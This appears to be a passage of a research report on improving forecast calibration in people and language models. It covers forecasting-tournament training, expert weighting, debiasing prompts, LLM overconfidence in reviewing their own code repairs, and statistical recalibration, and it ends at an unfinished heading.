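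Even the organisers can confuse the two kinds of question. The institute had to revise a LEAP report, and its announcement in *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error over a question that had asked panellists to predict how other panellists would answer. "Thirty per cent of experts will choose this scenario" is a forecast of experts' answers, so it doesn't mean that the scenario has a 30% chance of happening.

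## Do training, instructions and structured methods make people's forecasts better calibrated?

A short course in probability makes people's forecasts somewhat better calibrated, at least on questions about world politics, and it seems to improve their discrimination more. The best evidence comes from a 2011 to 2015 tournament in which researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of forecasting. The evidence for other ways to improve calibration is weaker, because researchers mostly tested them on trivia questions, in single sessions or without random assignment.

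### An hour of training

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, sponsored the tournament. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to probability training, scenario training or no training. It also assigned each person to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to work in a team.

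The probability module took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for a reference class, to average estimates from models, polls and experts, and to extrapolate trends. It also described common errors, including overconfidence and base-rate neglect, and included questions to check that people had understood. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and to avoid errors such as predicting too much change.

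*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) followed the training, which never took more than an hour, through all four years. The analysis included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year.

| Year and training | People trained | People untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 1, scenario | 113 | 152 | 11% |
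| 2, combined | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3, combined | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4, combined | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The last row is less reliable than the others because the average scores printed for that year favour the untrained group, which contradicts the stated result. Counting only persistent forecasters also weakens the randomisation a little, since training affected how many questions people attempted in the first year.

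A 10% improvement is modest. In the first year, people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.20 without training and 0.18 with probability training, measured halfway through the time a question was open. (These scores are half those Mellers and colleagues report, because they use Brier's original scale.) On a yes-or-no question, scores of 0.20 and 0.18 correspond to giving about 55% and 58% to the outcome that happens.

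Most of the gain probably came from better discrimination. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years and found only about 3% overconfidence. Training halved this over the following year, and training and teamwork together reduced it to 1%, but there was little overconfidence to remove. A forecaster who is always 3 points too confident has a calibration term of 0.03², or 0.0009. Even if all the overconfidence came from one forecast in ten that was 30 points too confident, the term would be 0.009, less than half of the 0.02 gain from training. Mellers and colleagues also found a much clearer effect on discrimination than on calibration, where the effect was only just statistically significant in each year.

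The overconfidence was worst in forecasts of 100%. About 70% of those made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were correct, compared with about 90% of those made in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update.

The benefit of training lasted for a whole tournament season, about eight to ten months, which is better than in older studies. In one that Moore and colleagues describe, people had 45 minutes of instruction and 22 one-hour practice sessions, but the benefits faded and carried over poorly to other tasks. But the project's forecasters could reread their training module at any time, and those who returned for another year stayed in the same group. The results therefore don't show how long the benefit of an hour of training would last without reminders.

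Chang and colleagues also looked at which parts of the training mattered. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used in explaining a forecast. Explanations that cited comparison classes (also called reference classes) were associated with better scores, but those that cited the principles about political knowledge were not. Forecasters who cited post-mortems did worse, presumably because people hold a post-mortem after a bad forecast. Using comparison classes might not have caused the better scores either, because people may use a base rate mainly on questions that have a good one, and such questions may be easier.

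### Teams, practice and selection

Teamwork helped more than training did. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, again divided by two. The superforecasters are the 60 people who made up the top 2% in the first year, whom the project put into five elite teams.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
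| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, superforecasters scored 0.10 better than untrained people working alone. In the table, training accounts for 0.015 of that difference, working in a team for another 0.04, and being a superforecaster for the remaining 0.045. People were randomly assigned to training and teams, but not to superforecaster status, so the last difference reflects effort and good teammates as well as talent. Superforecasters put in more effort, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

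Luck can't explain much of the superforecasters' lead, because a lead due to luck would have shrunk in later years. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they didn't slip back towards the average in either of the next two years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the project's forecasters, also found that skill was surprisingly consistent. The better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded.

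The evidence that practice helps is weaker. Chang and colleagues found that people who had already taken part for a year did not do significantly better than newcomers. Those who made more forecasts per question did score better, which the researchers call "targeted practice". But someone who revises a forecast whenever there is news will score better whether or not she has learned anything about forecasting. (This doesn't explain away the benefits of training and teamwork, which remained when Mellers and colleagues allowed for how early and how often people forecast.)

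*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) investigates why these remedies help. Suppose a forecaster has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. If she learns the first result, she will say 0% or 50%, and this variation comes from information. If she wrongly believes that the coin favours heads, her forecasts will be too high on average, which is bias. If she reacts to an unrelated toss, the resulting variation in her forecasts is noise. Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and selection all worked mainly by reducing noise, although the training was meant to correct biases.

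Training may still have reduced overconfidence, because "bias" in this model means only that forecasts are too high or too low on average. A forecaster who says 95% when she should say 80%, and 5% when she should say 20%, has no bias in that sense because her errors cancel, and much of her exaggeration appears as noise in the model.

If noise is the main problem, averaging forecasts should help. Satopää and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Slides on the research from the business school INSEAD (2023) also recommend noise audits, in which several people judge the same case separately. A developer could give five evaluators the same test results and compare their probabilities.

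Training and teamwork did not improve forecasts of one rare event. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.655 of untrained people working alone. One such miss doesn't count against using base rates, but a safety evaluator who uses them well should expect to score worse than a pessimist whenever the rare event happens.

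### Weighting experts by their record

Averaging gives everyone the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed an alternative that he called the classical model, in which experts earn weight by answering test questions well. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. It works as follows:

1. The analyst writes "seed" questions from the experts' own field. She knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
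2. For each seed question, and for the questions that really matter, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers fell into each of the four intervals that these values create. For a calibrated expert, the long-run shares *p* are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
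4. She compares the actual shares *s* with *p* to get a calibration score.
5. She calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ranges.
6. She multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, or sets the weight to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is

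$$C = P\!\left(\chi^2_3 \;\ge\; 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly, so higher is better, unlike the calibration term in the Brier score. The information score for one question is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

where *r* is the share of the plausible range that each interval covers. If the plausible range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has told the analyst nothing and scores 0. One who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16.

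Here are three invented experts who have answered ten seed questions, with a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Average information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fairly narrow ranges | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 79% |
| B, very narrow ranges | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |
| C, very wide ranges | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 21% |

Equal weighting would give a third of the say to B, whose ranges missed six answers in ten.

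Experts like B are common. Across 33 commissioned studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a calibration score below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But in 25 of the studies, at least one expert had an acceptable score. Performance weights produced the best combination of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies, and equal weights in only three. Letting the experts pick the best among themselves doesn't seem to work. In the few studies where they rated each other, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance.

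The main criticism is that these comparisons use the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weights. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, questioned in 2008 whether performance weights would keep their advantage on questions that weren't used to set them. Researchers later tried every way of dividing the seed questions into one set for weighting and another for testing. Performance weights still did better, although their calibration was worse on the test questions than on the ones used for weighting. Nobody could compare the methods on the questions the experts were consulted to answer, because those answers rarely arrive in time.

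Ten questions are also a small sample. Two more answers outside expert A's ranges would cut her calibration score from 0.68 to 0.31 and more than halve the product that determines her weight. The formula treats the seed questions as independent, so a single surprise that affects several of them can ruin the score of an expert who is usually well calibrated.

Good seed questions for AI safety would be about unpublished measurements. For example, an analyst could ask how many of 100,000 replies from a newly released model contain invented facts, or in how many of 500 simulated hacking exercises the model attacks an outside target. A developer could collect the experts' ranges before showing anyone the results. General knowledge questions would be easier to write, but in one of the first studies of the method, experts' performance on almanac questions did not predict their performance in their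 own field.

Even with good seed questions, an expert who can predict how often a model invents facts may have no special insight into whether it will help someone build a weapon. And if all the seed questions concern one model, one surprise can affect all the answers. If that model turns out much more capable than expected, the method will give most of the weight to whoever predicted the highest capabilities at the time.

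### Asking people to argue with themselves

Instructions are cheaper than training or seed questions, but a warning about bias does little by itself. Fischhoff and Slovic found that people stayed overconfident even after hearing that a task was difficult. Chang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, call teaching people about errors the cheapest method and apparently the least effective. Telling people exactly what to do works better.

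In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two instructions for reducing bias on students who supported or opposed the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. People on each side usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told students to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Similarly, when an AI model passes a safety test, an evaluator could ask whether she would have trusted the test if the model had failed.

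That experiment measured how fairly people judged evidence, not how well calibrated their probabilities were. Koriat and colleagues measured calibration in 1980 and found that people became somewhat better calibrated when they wrote down reasons against their chosen answer to a general-knowledge question. Writing down reasons in favour made no difference.

Lowering people's confidence can make their calibration better or worse. Suppose that arguing the other side lowers everyone's confidence by 10 percentage points, which doesn't make anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If someone says 90% and is right 70% of the time, her calibration term improves from 0.04 to 0.01. But if she says 60% and is right 80% of the time, it worsens from 0.04 to 0.09.

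Asking people to list what they don't know may avoid this problem. In 2017, Daniel Walters and colleagues had people do this before stating their confidence in their answers to trivia questions. It reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative answer did. It lowered confidence mainly on subjects where people had been overconfident, and did not change it where they hadn't been.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and then explains why. The evidence for this method is only about its effect on confidence. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested it in 2010 on 178 people who assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

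Of these instructions, starting from a reference class has the best support. It was part of the training that worked in the tournament, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which teaching people to do this reduced base-rate neglect more than pointing out the bias did. But no tournament group received only this instruction, so its separate effect is unknown.

### Forecasting with a bad assistant

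*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could give people this kind of advice while they forecast. The researchers randomly gave 991 people recruited online one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in 2023. The researchers told one of these to follow the principles of superforecasting, such as starting from a base rate and balancing the arguments, and the other to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The third assistant was an older, weaker model told not to give forecasts.

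Participants estimated six quantities for the end of December 2023, including a stock index, the number of commercial flights, and the bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. The table gives their average errors, where lower is better, in units of the control group's standard deviation. The last column uses medians, which extreme answers barely affect.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without bitcoin | Medians, without bitcoin |
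|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident, neglects base rates | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant reduced errors by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is odd, because the good assistant's own forecasts were more accurate on every question when the researchers asked both assistants directly. For example, the good assistant overestimated the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean by 20%, and the bad one by 471%.

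The bitcoin question explains part of the result. Bitcoin's hash rate is an enormous number that few people know, and some participants apparently confused it with bitcoin's price. The bad assistant tended to exaggerate, which on this question moved people's forecasts in the right direction. Schoenegger and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the data, so the ranking without that question needs a new test.

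But people with the bad assistant still beat the control group when the bitcoin question was excluded, at 0.47 against 0.67. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler explanation is that even a biased estimate stops people from being wrong by a factor of a thousand. The medians fit this explanation. People with the bad assistant had a much worse median than the control group, which suggests that it prevented wild guesses but made more typical answers worse.

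The experiment also couldn't show whether an overconfident assistant made participants less well calibrated, because they gave a single number for each of the six quantities, with no range or probability. Every participant had some assistant, so the results don't show whether people would have done better without one.

### Learning from an AI's confidence

A later experiment did measure calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 with predictions from an AI system that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new images without help.

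Each participant saw the AI's predictions in one of three forms. The original probabilities were too cautious given how often the AI was right. The recalibrated probabilities were accurate and therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third form gave only the answer, "blast" or "non-blast". Afterwards, only the people who had seen the original probabilities were better calibrated themselves. Their calibration term fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups hardly changed.

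The novices were right only about 70% of the time, too rarely to justify the near-certainty that the AI's accuracy warranted. This is probably why a well-calibrated AI was a poor example for them to follow. Before seeing the cautious probabilities, when people said they were 90% sure, they were right roughly two-thirds of the time. Afterwards, they were right about 77% of the time.

People learned from the cautious display to be less confident in general, but not which cells were hard to judge, since classification accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups. If an organisation has enough scored forecasts from someone, it can make the same correction with a formula, without training them. The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

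The two groups that didn't see the cautious probabilities were still about as overconfident in the final test as at the start, despite getting immediate feedback on 100 images in the first phase. In earlier experiments cited in the study, learning the right answer after each question also failed to improve calibration. Quick feedback may therefore explain less of weather forecasters' good calibration than it appears to. Successful training programmes have mostly combined instruction with feedback on each person's own pattern of errors, and estimating that pattern often takes 100 or more judgements. An AI evaluator who assesses a few releases a year would need decades to make that many judgements from releases alone.

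### Would this work for AI safety experts?

None of the studies described here tested a way to improve the calibration of experts predicting AI safety outcomes. The closest evidence is on choosing forecasters by their track record, and it is mixed. Superforecasters came closer than virologists to the result of the 2025 laboratory trial, though the difference could be due to chance. In 2022, they had done worse than AI experts at predicting how fast AI would improve.

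The questions about world politics were well suited to training. They stayed open for 102 days on average, had clear answers, and often had a usable base rate, such as the number of deadly clashes at sea. Forecasters could also choose which questions to answer, whereas safety evaluators can't skip hard ones and may not find a reference class that others accept.

Some of the advice might even do harm. Scenario training taught people to avoid predicting too much change, which is sensible when forecasting whether governments will survive the year, since most do. But forecasters of AI benchmarks have more often predicted too little change, and training that reinforced this tendency would make their forecasts worse. Anyone adapting the training for AI would have to decide whether people in this field tend to predict too much change or too little, and there is little evidence so far.

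The project paid its forecasters a fixed sum regardless of accuracy, and none of them gained if a particular answer came true. An employee whose company wants to launch a model has a motive to predict that it is safe, and can follow the advice to start from a reference class but still choose the class that makes the launch look safe.

Averaging several evaluators' forecasts is the method most likely to also improve predictions about AI safety, because it reduces random error in any subject, though it doesn't remove biases the evaluators share.

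## Do debiasing prompts make language models better forecasters?

Telling a language model to avoid overconfidence does little to improve its forecasts of world events. In a test of 37 added instructions, none clearly helped and two made the forecasts worse. Instructions to look for faults have worked better when a model judges finished work. Correcting a model's probabilities with a formula can improve calibration more, if there are enough past forecasts to fit the formula.

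Language models now produce risk forecasts, including AIRO's weekly probabilities of catastrophe, and researchers have proposed using them in place of experts in safety cases. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the AI forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government. Adding one sentence to a prompt would be a very easy way to improve such forecasts if it could remove a known bias.

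### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about politics, economics and similar subjects. The benchmark ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from data series such as share prices and takes the rest from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the test gave *p* = 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had put the best models 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters and expected parity in November.

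For the human side of the comparison, the institute extrapolates from superforecasters' predictions that it last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to racing against people who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. The institute plans to collect new predictions from people this autumn.

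The market questions also have a problem, because entrants can see the market's current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August no entrant had reliably beaten the price it was given, and 442 had done worse. An AI system could therefore come close to superforecasters on these questions partly by staying close to the price.

Live competitions avoid the first problem. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared a team of AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. The AI team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, where zero means the teams performed equally well. The score in the previous comparison, in 2025, was −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Then, on 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came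 second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These systems search the news, combine several forecasts and sometimes use several models. Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. A good competition score doesn't rule out overconfidence either. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies writes that AI forecasters are hard to beat but "sometimes too confident in their reasoning".

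### Thirty-eight prompts

The most thorough test of prompts used much weaker models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions were about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy that year. The control prompt only asked for a probability, and 37 others added or changed an instruction.

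The base-rate prompt contained the question "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" followed by an instruction to start from that figure and adjust it for the case at hand. The overconfidence prompt added one sentence, "Be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties in your prediction."

The table shows how some of the instructions changed the Brier score. A negative change is an improvement. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

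| Added instruction | Change, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | 13.4 points |
| Think in frequencies | −0.014 | −0.019* | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | −0.016* | 15.9 |
| Imagine the forecast has failed (premortem) | −0.008 | −0.013 | 15.4 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 | −0.006 | 17.1 |
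| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 | 13.7 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* | 19.9 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them, select one | +0.033* | +0.028* | 17.5 |

According to the study's abstract, references to base rates "yield slight benefits", but no prompt showed a significant benefit in the main analysis. The abstract's claim is based on a simpler analysis, which treats the roughly 390 forecasts for each prompt as independent even though all four models answered the same 100 questions. A prompt that happens to suit one question may therefore help several models at once. The main analysis accounts for differences between questions and between models, so it deserves more weight.

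The main analysis also appears to contain an error that makes the base-rate prompt look less promising than it was. The prompt's test statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.04 before correction and 0.25 after correcting for 37 comparisons. The paper reports 0.25 as the uncorrected value and 0.77 as the corrected one, which is what applying the correction twice would give. The benefit isn't significant at 0.25 either, but that value is more compatible with a small real effect than 0.77 is.

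An improvement of 0.011 would be worth having if it were real. On ForecastBench, the best models' scores improved by about 0.015 in the year to October 2025, so the instruction would be worth perhaps nine months of progress. (The two figures come from different questions, so the comparison is rough.)

In the second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 prompts, and none significantly improved the forecasts. Some combined the more promising instructions from the first study, and others came from other researchers or automatic prompt writers. The study also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Combining the instructions to start from the base rate and to reason step by step changed the score by 0.000 in the main analysis, although each had seemed to help on its own. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several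 different conditions, made the score worse by 0.023. The study reused the same 100 questions, so it couldn't show whether the first study's results would hold on new ones.

Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus reports that using a program to search for better prompts significantly improved the forecasts of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and moderately improved those of GPT-4.1, but did not improve those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 also worked on another OpenAI model, but not on Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. A developer who changes models might therefore have to search for a new prompt.

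### Why a warning had little to correct

A likely reason the overconfidence warning failed is that the forecasts were already cautious. Under the control prompt, they were only 13.4 percentage points from 50% on average, so a typical forecast was around 37% or 63%. The models had little basis for confidence, since they had no news to read and some questions were about whether a temperature or an interest rate would be higher a week later.

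The study's published averages allow a rough check of this explanation. They imply that the best uniform correction would have moved each control forecast about a tenth of the way towards 50%, improving the Brier score by less than 0.001. A model that followed the warning perfectly, but couldn't otherwise tell good forecasts from bad ones, could hardly have improved its score. The warning moved forecasts slightly further from 50%, to an average distance of 13.7 points, so the models may not have followed it at all.

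This is an interpretation, because the researchers didn't test why the warning failed, and it doesn't fully explain the two harmful prompts. Bayesian reasoning produced the boldest forecasts, and boldness without a basis hurts accuracy, but step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts bolder without making them worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning.

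### Too sure of its own work

Language models are overconfident when they judge their own answers, so debiasing prompts have something to correct. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct.

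The models also showed the hard-easy effect that psychologists find in people, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. One set of questions asked for the age at which a person of a given sex would die, and for the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The models gave an average probability of 34% that their guesses were within one year, but the true figure was 9.6%. On the easier science and reading questions, they were mostly underconfident.

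The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other six models. So at least on this task, using a reasoning model avoided much of the overconfidence without a debiasing prompt.

Confidence in an answer differs from a forecast of an event. A trivia question already has an answer, so a model that knew enough could be right every time. Nobody can know for certain whether a government will fall next year, so even an ideal forecaster should often say 40% or 60%. A model may be too sure of its trivia answers but sensibly cautious about elections, so a study of one can't establish how well calibrated the model is on the other.

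Judging finished work is closer to what a safety reviewer does. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. The same models then reviewed the repairs and estimated the probability that each was correct. In a second version, the researchers instructed the reviewing model to search for bugs before giving a probability.

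| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate after an ordinary review | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 34 points |

Searching for bugs reduced the models' overconfidence by up to 15 points, but it remained severe in all three. The average distance between stated probabilities and actual success rates fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One repair that failed had added a missing field to a database query. Its estimated chance of success was 85% in an ordinary review but 25% in the fault-finding review, because a later step would drop the field again.

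The fault-finding instruction cut GPT's estimates by 12 points for repairs that failed and 11 points for repairs that worked, so it lowered GPT's confidence without making it better at telling the two apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Looking for faults seems to have helped those two models find real ones, but with only 100 tasks, the difference between failures and successes wasn't statistically significant for either model.

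### A warning against optimism

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried a warning about a different bias. They gave 16 models 60 invented scenarios, such as a person taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. Their score is

$$\text{score} = P(\text{success}) - \big(100 - P(\text{failure})\big)$$

with both probabilities in per cent. They call a positive score optimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, including 10.0 for GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones. The researchers then warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they count as removing about a third of the bias.

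The formula doesn't really measure optimism, because the score is positive whenever the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, whichever of them is too high. The paper's opening example, a model that gives success 70% and failure 15%, sounds optimistic but scores −15, which counts as pessimistic. A model that always exaggerates success and gives failure the remainder scores zero.

A safer reading is that most of the models gave too much probability to whichever outcome the question named. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 resolved questions about real events, is consistent with this. Events that the models gave about a 50% chance typically happened less than half the time. If models do favor the named outcome, asking about both outcomes and averaging the answers might work better than a warning about optimism. For the exam,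 a model that gave a 60% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of failing would end up with a 55% chance of passing.

The scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to show whether 46.0% was more accurate than 49.5%. The researchers also tried the warning on only one model. The same warning could have worsened the forecasts of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already scored as pessimistic.

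### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Instead of asking a model to correct itself, a forecaster can change its probabilities with a formula. The usual method is Platt scaling, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies to forecasts from language models. Written in odds, it is

$$\text{new odds} = e^{b} \times (\text{old odds})^{a}$$

The number *a* moves forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is between 0 and 1. The number *b* moves all forecasts up or down. One chooses the values that would have given the best log score on past questions and applies them to new forecasts.

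If *a* is √3, or about 1.73, and *b* is 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. Its odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and raising them to the power of 1.73 gives 4.34, which is a probability of 81%. The squared calibration error starts at 0.01 whether events given a 70% forecast happen 80% or 60% of the time, but the change reduces it to almost zero in the first case and raises it to 0.045 in the second.

Researchers have tried this value of *a* on real forecasts, with mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that searches for evidence, averages several runs and then applies the √3 correction to offset language models' tendency to hedge. With the correction, it beat a superforecaster baseline. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to a different set of forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A fixed correction doesn't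 suit every model, because models hedge by different amounts and some don't hedge.

Adjusting a model's probabilities to fit its past record is safer than using a debiasing prompt. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, went further and trained a small language model to correct another model's forecasts. The small model reads each question and the first model's probability, and it was trained on both outcomes and human forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. On 1,614 later questions, its forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those from traditional corrections or from models trained specifically for forecasting. Including the human forecasts in training consistently improved its ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not.

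Tests can easily overstate how much a fitted correction improves forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that its results may be optimistic. In some of its tests, the data used to fit the correction included forecasts of the same questions made on other dates, and therefore some of the answers.

Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the fault-finding prompt. But giving every repair a 35% chance of success would have done about as well as the scaling. Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it doesn't help anyone decide which repairs to trust. The fault-finding prompt may help with this, at least for Gemini and Claude, because a reviewer who finds an actual bug has evidence against that particular repair.

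### Averaging and training

Averaging reduces random error in models' forecasts, as it does in people's, but adding more models soon stops helping. In the spring tournament, the best single AI system scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten systems scored about −2, and teams of more than ten did worse, probably because they included weaker forecasters.

Models also make the same mistakes as each other. Before attempting the repairs, Kaddour and colleagues' three models predicted whether each attempt would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Averaging the models' predictions would have corrected almost none of these errors.

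Training a model on questions with known answers can improve discrimination as well as calibration. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models learned to predict which research ideas would work better. Their Brier scores improved from about 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, to between 0.16 and 0.21.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compared training to a prompt and to Platt scaling. Models read the results of up to 16 biology experiments and gave the probability that a related hypothesis was true. By design, exactly half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, rating a true one higher than a false one about three times in four. But their probabilities were too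 low on average, and their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

Prompting the models to start from a base rate of 50% modestly improved calibration but worsened discrimination. Training a much smaller open model improved both, and its best version scored 0.177 and rated the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time. Platt scaling corrected calibration nearly as well as training did, but left discrimination unchanged.

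When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, the gains in calibration carried over but the gains in discrimination did not. Half the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model that had learned to centre its answers on 50% would be well calibrated in all of them. The calibration gains may therefore not extend to real forecasting questions, where the base rate doesn't match the one in training.

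### Do the results hold for current models and AI safety?

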